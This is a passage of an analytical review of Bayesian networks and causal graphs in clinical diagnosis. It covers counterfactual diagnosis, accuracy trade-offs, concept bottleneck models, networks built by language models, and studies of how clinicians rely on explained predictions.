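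Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) give a more dangerous example in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*. In one set of hospital data, patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia because doctors treated them more aggressively. A model that learned only the association would count asthma as protective, and a hospital relying on it might treat asthmatic patients less aggressively. One could even call an arrow from asthma to survival causal here, since asthma led to better care, which led to survival. But the arrow would hold only as long as doctors kept giving that care, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether the care is needed.

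Selection is a separate problem. Tuberculosis and lung cancer are independent among all patients at the chest clinic. But if a researcher had records only for patients with an abnormal X-ray, 5.5% of those with tuberculosis would have lung cancer, compared with 53.3% of those without it, because of explaining away. Given these records, a program would link the two diseases, and tuberculosis would appear to protect strongly against lung cancer.

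Hospital datasets nearly always contain a selected group of patients. Every woman in the Irish data already had gestational diabetes, so two independent causes of the condition could appear negatively related. Every patient in the Danish data had been referred for suspected lung cancer. A person who has never smoked may need more worrying symptoms than a smoker to be referred, which could distort the links between smoking and the blood tests.

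### Diagnosis by imagined cure

If the arrows are causal, a program can do more than calculate how likely each disease is. Richens and colleagues define diagnosis as identifying the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms, and argue that a disease can be likely without causing any of them. Their example is an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients, but it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, so a good doctor would suggest something like angina.

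They propose two measures. Expected disablement is the number of the patient's symptoms that would be expected to disappear if the disease were cured:

expected disablement of *D* = Σ P(symptom would be absent | findings, do(*D* = no))

The sum covers the symptoms that the patient has. Each term is a counterfactual probability because it concerns whether a patient who has the symptom would have had it without the disease. The other measure, expected sufficiency, is the expected number of symptoms that would remain if every other possible cause were removed.

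The chest clinic network shows how the rankings can differ. Suppose that an abnormal X-ray is the only finding.

| Disease | Probability | Probability that a cure would clear the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 50.6% | 0% |
| Lung cancer | 48.9% | 45.9% |
| Tuberculosis | 9.2% | 8.3% |

Bronchitis is the most probable disease because the abnormal X-ray suggests cancer, cancer suggests smoking and smoking suggests bronchitis. But no chain of arrows leads from bronchitis to the X-ray, so curing bronchitis would not change the result. Cancer comes first in the counterfactual ranking. Its counterfactual score is slightly below its probability because some patients with cancer would have had an abnormal X-ray anyway.

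The last column requires an assumption that no data can confirm. A disease that leaves the frequency of headaches at 50% might affect nobody's headaches, or it might cause headaches in everyone who would otherwise have had none and prevent them in everyone else. In either case, even a perfect experiment would find headaches in 50% of people with the disease and 50% of people without it. Richens and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by using the noisy-OR rule, under which a disease can cause a symptom but never prevent one. The table above makes the same assumption. A doctor who wants to check a counterfactual diagnosis therefore has to accept the rule as well as the arrows and the probabilities.

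### The test against 44 doctors

Richens and colleagues, who worked at Babylon Health, tested the idea on one of the company's three-layer networks. A panel of doctors wrote 1,671 short cases, each describing a typical patient with a known disease, and other doctors checked them. The programs ranked diseases either by probability or by one of two counterfactual measures. They all used the same network, so any difference in results came only from the ranking method. The two counterfactual measures gave almost identical results, and the figures that follow are for expected sufficiency.

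The counterfactual ranking placed the true disease higher in 24.7% of the cases and lower in 1.9%. Its advantage was just 2.5 percentage points when each program could name only one disease, but it made about 30% fewer errors when each could name more than five. The improvement was largest for rare diseases.

Forty-four doctors each diagnosed at least 50 of the cases, listing as many possible diseases as they wished (2.6 on average). The programs had to return lists of the same length as the doctors'. The true disease was on the doctors' lists 71.4% of the time, on the list of most probable diseases 72.5% and on the counterfactual list 77.3%. The counterfactual program did at least as well as 33 of the 44 doctors, although the result was statistically clear for only 20 of them.

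Written cases have a known answer, whereas the diagnosis in a hospital record may be wrong. But written cases may favour the counterfactual method. A doctor who writes a case of angina will mostly include symptoms that angina causes, which gives an advantage to a program that looks for the disease explaining the most symptoms. Real patients often have several diseases and mention symptoms unrelated to the main one. Doctors working from a written case also can't examine the patient or ask further questions, though in this test they got additional notes that the programs could not use.

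The test also scored programs only on whether the true disease was on their list. It did not check the counterfactuals, because nobody observed whether symptoms disappeared after a cure. The results are good evidence that the ranking improves diagnosis of such cases, but weaker evidence that the network's arrows describe causes.

The original paper declared no competing interests. In *Author Correction*, Richens, Lee and Johri (2021) disclosed that all three were Babylon employees and announced the release of the data and code, so other researchers can now repeat the comparison.

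Babylon's product had attracted criticism before the paper appeared. According to the London School of Economics, the oncologist David Watkins posted a video in February 2019 that showed the company's chatbot assessing a simulated 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump and listing osteoporosis among the most likely diagnoses. Osteoporosis may have appeared because it is common at that age. Ranking diseases by expected disablement would prevent this kind of error, because a disease with no causal route to the breast lump would score zero.

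Babylon went public in 2021 with a value of more than $3.5 billion, but its shares collapsed as losses mounted, according to pharmaphorum's *Two Babylon Health divisions have been sold to eMed*. In August 2023 it put its British holding company and its AI research division into administration, a form of insolvency, according to UKTN's *Digital health firm Babylon puts two divisions into administration* (2023). The American company eMed bought the clinical business, which served about 100,000 patients in Britain. BusinessCloud reported that eMed also took over the research division. The ranking method still needs to be tested on real patients, and Babylon's financial failure is not evidence against it.

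### What a doctor can infer from an arrow

An arrow drawn by experts represents their belief about the disease. A doctor can read it as causal if there is independent evidence for it, such as a trial or a well-understood mechanism, and should otherwise treat it as informed opinion. The arrow's direction is usually safer to trust, since clinicians know, for example, that smoking comes before lung cancer. Whether the link exists at all may be less certain, as the disputed fracture arrows show.

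If a program learned the arrow from records, the doctor can infer only that the two variables were associated in those patients and that the other recorded variables did not explain the association. The arrow might justify running a trial, but not changing a treatment. Its direction is informative only if converging arrows or the order of events determined it. Even then, a hidden common cause or the way patients were selected could have produced the link.

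Many networks mix the two methods, for example when experts rule out impossible directions and a program chooses among the remaining graphs. A doctor then needs to know where each arrow came from, which the finished graph does not show unless its developers label the arrows. Butz and colleagues found that in 402 of 637 answers, lay people preferred explanations they could act on, such as eating a banana to avoid heartburn, to explanations such as having less stomach acid. If clinicians share this preference, they are most likely to act on the arrows from treatments and habits, so developers should label those first.

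## What graphs cost in accuracy and scope

The case for graphs also depends on whether they predict well enough. The evidence that they do is fairly good for tabular data, in which each input, such as a patient's age or lactate level, has a name and a value. Images and free text are harder, and developers using them usually have to combine the graph with a deep network.

### The disputed trade-off

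In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that on well-prepared tabular data, logistic regression or a short list of rules often predicts about as well as a deep network or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. At least for tabular data, Rudin rejects as a myth many researchers' assumption that highly accurate models have to be hard to understand. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by interpreting the results, which helped them correct the data and discover false assumptions.

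Rudin also thinks publishing habits exaggerate the advantage of complex models. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and competing methods poorly.

There is also a theoretical argument for readable models. Many different models can fit the same records equally well, as in the example of the letter R on the X-rays. Rudin calls the models that come close to the best accuracy the Rashomon set, and argues that a large and varied set probably contains a readable model. Having so many equally good models makes deep networks harder to inspect, but it also improves developers' chances of finding a readable alternative. The argument doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists for any particular problem, or that it will be a Bayesian network. Rudin adds that finding one can take a lot of computation and expertise.

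*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but it states that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. This is a problem for graphs because small networks are the easiest for clinicians to check. A graph simple enough for a doctor to follow at the bedside may be too small to predict well.

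Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in accuracy for images, and proposes making the deep network itself easier to understand. One such network classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and is roughly as accurate as an ordinary network. A user can see which parts the network treated as similar, but a deep network still calculates the similarity.

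### How much complexity adds to patient records

A Scottish study of falls supports Rudin's claim about tabular data. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 245,614 people over 50 to predict when they would first have a fall or a related injury. It compared Cox regression, a standard equation for predicting the time to an event, with a random survival forest, which adapts the random forest to the same task. Both were scored by the C-index, which extends the AUC to the timing of events and is roughly the probability that, of two people, the one who falls sooner had the higher predicted risk. The Cox model scored 0.805 and the forest 0.820.

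They then used SHAP to find patterns the forest had learned and added these to the Cox model, which raised its score to 0.815. This closed two-thirds of the gap but required 221 terms for interactions between factors. A doctor could look up any one of these terms but would struggle to follow them all together.

A later analysis by Yan and Tsaftaris (2026) predicted falls within one year in 220,341 people. This time the method suggested only four interactions, pairing age with each of stroke, osteoporosis, frailty and a type of diuretic. With these and a few curved relationships, the C-index rose from 0.715 to 0.719. The improved model had slightly fewer parameters than the original because the method also removed 15 of the 59 inputs. Neither version of the study tested a Bayesian network, but both show that a readable model may lose little accuracy on records like these.

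*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* (Shayakhmetova, Tasbolatuly and colleagues, 2026) compared a Bayesian network with logistic regression and a random forest. The models predicted which of 8,285 people in an American health survey had antibodies against at least one of 19 allergens. Using two blood measurements, the Bayesian network reached an AUC of 0.808, logistic regression 0.809 and the random forest 0.808, each with a margin of error of about 0.01. Adding age and sex raised the scores to 0.820, 0.824 and 0.822, respectively. The whole network needs only 70 probabilities, and the nine that matter most fit into a three-by-three table.

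With this many people, the near-identical scores are good evidence that the models were about equally accurate. But there was little for a complex model to learn from this task. The risk group the network assigned (low, intermediate or high) depended only on the total level of one class of antibody, not on the other blood measurement.

*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records*, a hospital study of falls, reports an AUC of about 0.95 for a combination of complex models, compared with 0.82 for a model restricted to the risk factors in clinical guidelines. The complex models had more information as well as more flexibility, so the difference does not show how much complexity alone contributed. A readable model with the same inputs might have closed much of the gap.

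Many Bayesian networks also lose information because they divide measurements into categories. If a network records only whether lactate is above 2 mmol/L, a threshold that Agard and colleagues mention, it will treat a patient at 2.1 the same as a patient at 9. Finer categories keep more information but make the probability tables much larger. A node with three parents, each divided into ten ranges, needs 1,000 rows, and a hospital with data on 600 patients would have none for many of those rows. Agard and colleagues note that networks can use continuous values instead, but this requires stronger assumptions about how the values are distributed and may be harder for clinicians to interpret.

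### COVID-19 admissions in Pavia

*Bayesian Networks in the Management of Hospital Admissions* (Nicora, Catalano and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bayesian network with a random forest at the San Matteo hospital in Pavia, Italy. Both models used 24 inputs to predict whether a patient with COVID-19 would be admitted or treated at home. The researchers had data on 660 patients from the first wave in spring 2020 and kept 66 for testing. They later tested both models on 462 patients from the third wave, a year after the first.

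The network began as a small graph based on expert advice, in which the decision depended on age, sex and breathing difficulties. On the first test, this graph correctly identified 85% of the patients who were admitted, but it also recommended admission for about 80% of those whom doctors treated at home. Nicora and colleagues replaced it with a larger graph, using hill-climbing to add the other variables and more arrows.

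| | Network, first wave | Forest, first wave | Network, third wave | Forest, third wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Correct predictions | 76% | 71% | 71% | 75% |
| Admitted patients identified | 78% | 72% | 65% | 71% |
| Home patients identified | 73% | 69% | 82% | 82% |

The network did slightly better in the first wave and slightly worse in the third. Neither difference in error rates was statistically significant (p = 0.6 and p = 0.7), and Nicora and colleagues conclude that the two models predict similarly well.

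The first test is too small to support that conclusion. The network was right about 50 of the 66 patients and the forest about 47. If the models disagreed in 13 cases, with the network right in eight and the forest in five, the p-value would be about 0.6, as reported. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would run from about 6 percentage points in the forest's favour to 15 in the network's. If the models were equally accurate and disagreed at this rate, a study would need about 630 patients to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss in accuracy. The researchers also used the same 66 patients to choose the best model, which tends to make the chosen model look better than it is.

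The third-wave test is larger, but its p-value does not seem to match the published accuracies. Even allowing for rounding, the forest must have been right about at least 15 more patients than the network. For a gap of this size, the statistical test that Nicora and colleagues used could not give a p-value above about 0.4, however the errors were distributed. The p-value would be much lower if the models usually made the same mistakes, as they probably did. The forest identified about 19 more of the 315 admitted patients and did no worse among those treated at home. This may be a real advantage, and it would matter to a hospital worried about sending home patients who need a bed.

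Both models were judged against the doctors' original decisions, which were not always right. One 92-year-old man had no cough or breathing difficulties, and doctors sent him home although both models predicted admission. He returned a week later with worse symptoms and was admitted. Both predictions count as errors, although they may have been better than the doctors' decision.

### Survival after Gamma Knife treatment

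*A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians* (Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss of accuracy. The study used data on 1,738 Japanese patients whose cancer had spread to the brain and who were treated with Gamma Knife radiosurgery, which aims focused radiation at brain tumours. The network predicted how many months each patient would survive after treatment. Six neurosurgeons, who had not treated these patients and did not know the outcomes, made predictions for the same 350 test patients.

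The main measure was the root mean square error (RMSE). It is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count heavily. Uchiyama and colleagues also report

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average survival)

An *R*² of 1 is perfect. An *R*² of 0 is no better than predicting the average survival for everyone.

| Who or what made the predictions | RMSE in months | *R*² |
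|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 14.90 | −0.231 |
| Six neurosurgeons | 12.95 to 14.36 | −0.143 to 0.070 |
| Small neural network | 11.40 | 0.177 |
| Decision tree with two levels | 11.00 | 0.234 |
| Random forest | 10.84 | 0.256 |

The Bayesian network's squared errors were 23% larger than if it had predicted the average for everyone. Uchiyama and colleagues say its performance was within the range of the physicians'. Its mean absolute error of 8.96 months was within that range, but its RMSE was worse than that of all six physicians. Even the neurosurgeons did little better than if they had predicted the average, so the task was hard.

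The comparison with the other models is inexact because their scores are averages over repeated splits of the data rather than results for the same 350 patients. Survival seems to have varied more among those 350. If the random forest had the same *R*² on them, its RMSE would be about 11.6 months, more than three months lower than the network's. Median survival was only seven months, so this difference could matter to patients and their families.

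Uchiyama and colleagues attribute the gap to a well-established trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, but their decision tree is evidence against this explanation. The tree has two levels, so it sorts patients into at most four groups using at most two questions per patient, which makes it easier to follow than the Bayesian network. It was also nearly as accurate as the random forest and slightly more accurate than the small neural network. The Bayesian network's poor predictions therefore don't show that interpretable models must predict poorly.

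The reason for its poor performance is unclear, partly because the paper describes the network inconsistently. One passage says a hill-climbing program produced the first graph and an expert then adjusted it. Others say the graph came from a single expert neurosurgeon's knowledge. The paper also says in one place that the researchers divided survival into ten ranges and in another that they used five. With five equal groups, the longest-surviving fifth of patients would all share one range, which could cause large errors. A reader can't tell how much of the lost accuracy is due to the expert's arrows and how much to the ranges.

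Both the network and the neurosurgeons badly underestimated the survival of some patients who lived unexpectedly long. Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that both lacked information about what made these patients different, and propose adding variables such as molecular markers of the tumour. This is plausible. But any method that predicts a typical survival time for similar patients will greatly underestimate survival for the few who far outlive the rest, so the shared errors don't show that the network reasons like a neurosurgeon. The paper does not report whether the random forest missed the same patients.

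### Graphs that rely on a deep network to read images

A single X-ray pixel has no medical meaning, so a Bayesian network with pixels as nodes would be useless to a doctor. The Pavia researchers therefore used a deep network called X-RAIS to turn each chest X-ray into five numbers, for consolidation, infiltration, oedema, effusion and lung opacity. These numbers became nodes in the Bayesian network alongside 19 clinical inputs. A doctor could see how a high opacity score changed the probability of admission, but not why X-RAIS gave that score. The graph would label the score "lung opacity" even if X-RAIS had based it on a side marker.

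The chest clinic network shows how much such errors can matter. In this network, a patient with an abnormal X-ray has a 48.9% risk of lung cancer. Suppose a deep network labels 90% of abnormal X-rays and 20% of normal ones as abnormal. If the graph treats these labels as correct, it will assign a 48.9% risk to every patient whose X-ray is labeled abnormal. The true risk for these patients is 17.6%, because many of their X-rays are normal.

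Developers can correct this by adding a node for the deep network's report, with a table of its error rates. The Pavia network did something similar by learning its probabilities from the X-RAIS scores. But the correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If the deep network wrongly flagged 40% of normal X-rays at another hospital, the true risk after a positive report would be 10.8%, while the graph would still give 17.6%. The graph would not show the problem, so the hospital would have to test the deep network on its own X-rays.

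### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model applies the same idea to the whole prediction. A deep network first estimates whether an image shows each of several named concepts, such as an enlarged heart, and a second model predicts the diagnosis from these estimates alone. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the two parts mathematically. For an image *x* and *m* concepts,

prediction = *h*(*g*₁(*x*), *g*₂(*x*), …, *gₘ*(*x*))

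Each *g* is a concept detector that gives the probability that its concept is present, and *h* combines these probabilities into a prediction. If a detector indicates an enlarged heart and the radiologist disagrees, the radiologist can change that probability to zero and see the new prediction.

The second model can be a Bayesian network. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes one called XpertCausal, built using 40,083 chest X-rays and their reports. A deep network estimates the probability of each of 11 concepts. A noisy-OR graph, with arrows from diseases to concepts, then gives the probability of pneumonia, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung caused by leaking air) and three other conditions, or of no relevant finding. A radiologist decided which arrows to allow, and the program learned their strengths.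 With so few diseases, the software can calculate the probabilities exactly.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Graph with the radiologist's arrows | 0.797 |
| Graph with all possible arrows | 0.763 |
| Decision tree using the same concepts | 0.736 |
| Deep network without concepts | 0.683 |

The first three models used the same concept detectors, so the differences between them come from how they combined the concepts. Restricting the graph to arrows that a radiologist considered plausible raised the AUC by 0.034. In Pavia, a graph based on expert advice alone had failed. Expert knowledge seems to have helped more here because it limited what the program could learn from data, rather than replacing the data.

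The large advantage over the plain deep network is less convincing. The concept detectors learned from labels for 11 concepts, and this extra information may explain part of the gain. Rafferty and colleagues also extracted both the concepts and the diagnoses by searching the same radiology reports for phrases. One concept, "infection", is close to a diagnosis of pneumonia, so a report that mentions one may well mention the other. The result shows that a graph can improve on a particular deep network, but not that it would match the best current image models.

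A doctor can check XpertCausal's arrows and see which concepts contributed most to a diagnosis. For one patient with a mass near the root of the lung, it listed "mass" and an irregular outline in that area, which matched the radiologist's report. The concept detectors remain opaque, although radiologists can compare their output with the image. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, make this comparison easier by linking each concept to a place in the image. They report accuracy comparable to standard concept bottleneck models.

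Changing concepts one at a time can also expose a model's faults. In *Beyond Explanation*, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) used this method to find concepts that models for ultrasound images and chest X-rays relied on without good reason, and checked their findings with medical experts. They then retrained the models on examples chosen to correct these faults. Accuracy stayed the same or occasionally improved.

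These methods depend on the concepts being right. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) notes that the concept labels in medical datasets are often noisy or incomplete, partly because doctors disagree about what an image shows. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that correcting concepts by hand doesn't consistently improve predictions on images that differ from the training data. This may be because the second model has learned to compensate for the detectors' usual errors, so a doctor's correct value can make its predictions worse.

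Some developers train a concept bottleneck to imitate an existing deep network. *AnyBottle* (2026), which presents one such method, warns that if the original network relies on a shortcut, a faithful imitation may reproduce the shortcut instead of exposing it. A program also named the concepts, and nobody had to check the names. A detector that responds to side markers could therefore be named after a disease sign, which would falsely reassure a doctor who saw only the name.

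### Networks that language models build

Language models can reduce the work of building a Bayesian network. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to draw the arrows and reproduced the chest clinic network exactly. That network has been in print since 1988, so the model may have reproduced it from training data, which weakens the evidence. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) supplied finished graphs and used language models to estimate the probabilities. It reports that improving these estimates led to more accurate classification.

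*ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) combines these steps in a system that interviews patients. A language model reads a few clinical notes and lists the symptoms and risk factors, merging synonyms such as "wheeze" and "wheezing". For each disease, it selects a page from a source such as the NHS or MedlinePlus and keeps only the arrows that the page supports. It then estimates the probabilities for a noisy-OR network. For one set of invented patients with 49 possible conditions, the researchers used 144 cases to build the network and 882 to test the system.

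As in the MoBayes system, a language model turns the patient's words into findings and a Bayesian network updates the probabilities, but here the language model also chooses the next question. In simulated interviews, where another language model played the patient, the system diagnosed patients more accurately than language models working alone or with retrieved documents. Small models gained the most, and a hospital can run these more cheaply and without sending patients' data elsewhere. Real patients might be harder to interview, although the researchers also tested the system with a simulated patient who sometimes gave uncertain answers.

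A doctor can check each arrow in this network against the page that supports it. The probabilities have no supporting page, but they are labeled, so a doctor can still question them. In one example, a patient has been coughing for three weeks and recently coughed up blood. The network gives tuberculosis a probability of 89% and pneumonia 5%. It also assumes that 90.4% of pneumonia patients cough up blood. A chest physician would reject that figure because most people with pneumonia do not cough up blood. It may be a misprint, since the figure for coughing is identical.

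The doctor could also work out how much the error matters. To save time, the system treats each patient as having only one disease, and multiplies that disease's initial probability by the probabilities of the findings. If 10% of pneumonia patients coughed up blood instead of 90.4%, the probability of pneumonia would fall from 5% to about 0.6%, and tuberculosis would remain by far the most likely diagnosis. However, the one-disease assumption means the network can't represent a patient who has both pneumonia and bronchitis.

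The system's final answer is harder to check than the network. A language model lists five likely diagnoses after weighing the network's probabilities against the whole conversation, and it can depart from them. This may correct errors, for example when a patient mentions something the network has no node for. But if the language model moves a disease from fourth place to first, the doctor cannot find the reason in the tables and has only the language model's own explanation.

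## Whether explanations help clinicians rely on the right predictions

A doctor who can trace every step of a prediction may still follow it when it is wrong. The last premise in the argument for graphs is that checkable reasons lead to better-placed trust and better oversight. Experiments with people can test the claim about trust. Trust is well placed when clinicians avoid both overreliance, which means following wrong predictions, and underreliance, which means rejecting right ones.

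Clinicians can like an explanation, understand it and agree with the prediction even when their trust is misplaced. Their ratings of explanations and their trust can also be hard to separate. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, nurses and physicians who already trusted machine-learning models said the explanations were easier to understand. Each additional point of initial trust on the five-point scale went with 0.34 more points of reported understanding. A high rating for clarity may therefore partly reflect the participant's prior opinion of AI.

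### How to measure well-placed trust

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and a share *p* of its answers are right. If clinicians follow a share *a* of the right answers and reject a share *r* of the wrong ones, then

share of right decisions = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive raises *a* and lowers *r*. Suppose it makes clinicians 10 percentage points more likely to follow every prediction. If the model is right 80% of the time, they gain 8 points and lose 2, so the share of right decisions rises by 6 points. If the model is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. Average accuracy can therefore improve without the explanation helping clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones.

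*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured both rates on non-medical tasks. Some participants saw an AI's answer with an explanation written by a language model, and others saw the answer with the AI's predicted probability of being right. The last two rows of the table apply the formula to these results.

| | Written explanation | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
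| Right answers followed | 84.2% | 75.8% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right 80% of the time | 70.6% | 68.1% |
| Right decisions if the AI is right 60% of the time | 57.0% | 60.5% |

Chance could explain the differences between the forms of support in this experiment (p = 0.21 for following right answers and p = 0.055 for correcting wrong ones). If the differences are real, the written explanation is better only when the AI is right more than about 72% of the time. To choose between the two displays, a hospital would need to know how often clinicians follow right answers and correct wrong ones with each, and how often its model is right.

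### Ten clinicians in Pavia

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed clinicians predictions from a Bayesian network, including some that were wrong. This is the experiment with ten clinicians that Haas and colleagues mention. The participants worked at the San Matteo hospital in Pavia, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each assessed ten real COVID-19 patients from the same project as the network for hospital admissions.

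For each patient, the clinicians saw the network's prediction and explanation. They also saw the prediction of a second model, which combines many decision trees. This prediction came with two post hoc explanations, a SHAP chart and a small decision tree that the program AraucanaXAI grows to imitate the model for similar patients. The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how understandable it was and how much it helped them decide.

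The Bayesian network got the lowest ratings on both questions and SHAP the highest. When asked which explanation suited the case best, the infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time and the emergency doctors 44% of the time. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and 20 to 30 seconds on the network, which they often skipped because they found it hard to understand. One of them, an emergency doctor, liked AraucanaXAI's trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

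The researchers chose the cases so that the first five predictions each clinician saw were right and the last five were wrong. The clinicians knew that some would be wrong, but they agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. Of their 100 answers, 50 were about right predictions. Even if they agreed with all 50, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

Bergomi and colleagues see this as a sign of overreliance, but the experiment doesn't show that the explanations caused it. The clinicians said whether they agreed only after seeing all three explanations, so the figure can't be attributed to any one method. They never assessed the patients without a model, so some may have reached the same conclusions on their own. The order of the cases may also have mattered, because each clinician saw five good predictions before the first bad one.

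The wrong predictions may also have been defensible, because a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the doctors' original decision, which was not always right. The two clinicians who thought aloud found the wrongly predicted cases much harder to classify, and one of them spent longer on these patients' data. Both still agreed with 90% of all the predictions.

Agreement also varied with the clinicians' backgrounds, though a sample of ten can only suggest a pattern. Those with more years of experience tended to agree more. The three who said they were familiar with AI agreed with 70% to 80% of the predictions. The two who were sceptical about AI agreed with 90%, so their general scepticism evidently did not make them quicker to reject a particular prediction.

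### Sixteen clinicians and a trauma network

Kyrimi and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of their own program, which lists the findings that matter most and the unobserved variables through which they act. Sixteen clinicians assessed ten injured patients for coagulopathy (one passage of the paper swaps the two numbers). They first judged each patient without the model, then saw its prediction and, for half of the patients, the explanation. The researchers paired clinicians by expertise and, for each patient, showed the explanation to only one member of each pair.

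The explanation did not measurably increase trust in the prediction (p = 0.82). Clinicians also did not find the prediction more useful for confirming their assessment (p = 0.36) or revising it (p = 0.81). Their answers to "What would you do next?" were the same before and after they saw the model's output.

Clinicians' assessments of the patients changed after they saw the output (p = 0.003), but this result covers predictions both with and without explanations. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw the explanation assessed the risk as higher than those who saw only the prediction (p = 0.048). There was no such benefit for patients without coagulopathy (p = 0.98). The higher assessments are a change in the right direction, but they are weak evidence that the explanation helped. If it had no effect, five independent comparisons like these would produce at least one p-value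 below 0.05 about 23% of the time.

The study could not test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong predictions, because the researchers selected only cases that the model got right. Kyrimi and colleagues add that the clinicians were very experienced and that the predictions nearly always matched what they expected. The researchers also point out that trauma teams take certain standard steps whatever the predicted risk, which may be why nobody's plans changed.

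The explanations also resembled what the clinicians already thought. In 71% of the initial assessments, the program's list included at least half of the facts the clinician named as important. This is reassuring about the network, but it measures only how plausible the explanations are. A doctor who sees reasons much like their own has little cause to change their mind, even if both the doctor and the model have missed something.

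### Tests with the public

Other studies of Bayesian network explanations have mostly measured understanding. In *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022), Butz and colleagues asked people how well they felt they understood four kinds of explanation. According to Nyberg and colleagues, the survey included the method of Kyrimi and colleagues, two methods based on scenarios and arguments, and a description in words of the most probable combination of values. People can feel they understand a prediction and still misunderstand it, as the German cardiologists who misread the counterfactual table showed.

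Nyberg and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They recruited 124 people in Britain online, most with little or no experience of Bayesian networks. Each person answered questions about two small invented networks with written explanations, coloured and animated diagrams, both or neither. On questions about the effect of a finding, the route by which it acts and its interaction with other findings, the groups with explanations scored between 0.21 and 0.51 marks more per question, where a right answer earned one mark.

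This is a large improvement, and the questions about interactions cover explaining away, which doctors find hard to see in a graph. But the explanations contained most of the answers. They made no detectable difference on questions that required a further inference about a route. In one such question, participants had to say how the probability of a skin disease would change if the person had also eaten an ice cream sold mainly at the beach that causes the disease. A doctor who knows something about the patient that the explanation omits has to reason in a similar way. Unlike a doctor with the real software, the participants also couldn't enter new findings or open the tables.

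In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín also measured trust. They recruited 124 people and analysed the answers of the 88 who took enough time and passed a short quiz. Participants saw a network that an insurer might use for car accidents. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. Together, these facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants then read a route-by-route explanation in the style of Sevilla and colleagues.

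Most participants agreed that the explanation increased their trust, but they saw no wrong predictions, so we don't know whether it would also have increased their trust in those. Their written comments are more informative. Some asked where the network's initial probabilities came from and why it gave "no damage" the highest probability before any facts were known. Others noticed that the sizes of the changes in the diagram did not seem to match the text. The comments show that people without medical or statistical training can ask good questions about a graph, but not that they would have rejected a wrong prediction.

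### Heat maps for biased models

Larger experiments have tested explanations of other models. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that, in the clinical research, almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but does not necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong. Experiments have to compare predictions that come with explanations against predictions alone, because a prediction can be very helpful by itself. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, ten sonographers estimated the age of fetuses from images, and a model's predictions reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days.

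In a 2023 JAMA study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians saw some predictions from a standard model and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that overestimated the probability of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heat maps of the chest X-rays. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned the clinicians.

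| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to bias, a gain that could be due to chance (the 95% interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The maps were faithful enough to expose the fault, but most of the clinicians apparently didn't recognise what they meant. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that models could be biased in this systematic way.

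In a smaller experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations unaided, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps, leaving at least a month between readings. The radiologists followed the AI's wrong recommendations more often than, in the article's words, "the field may be comfortable admitting".

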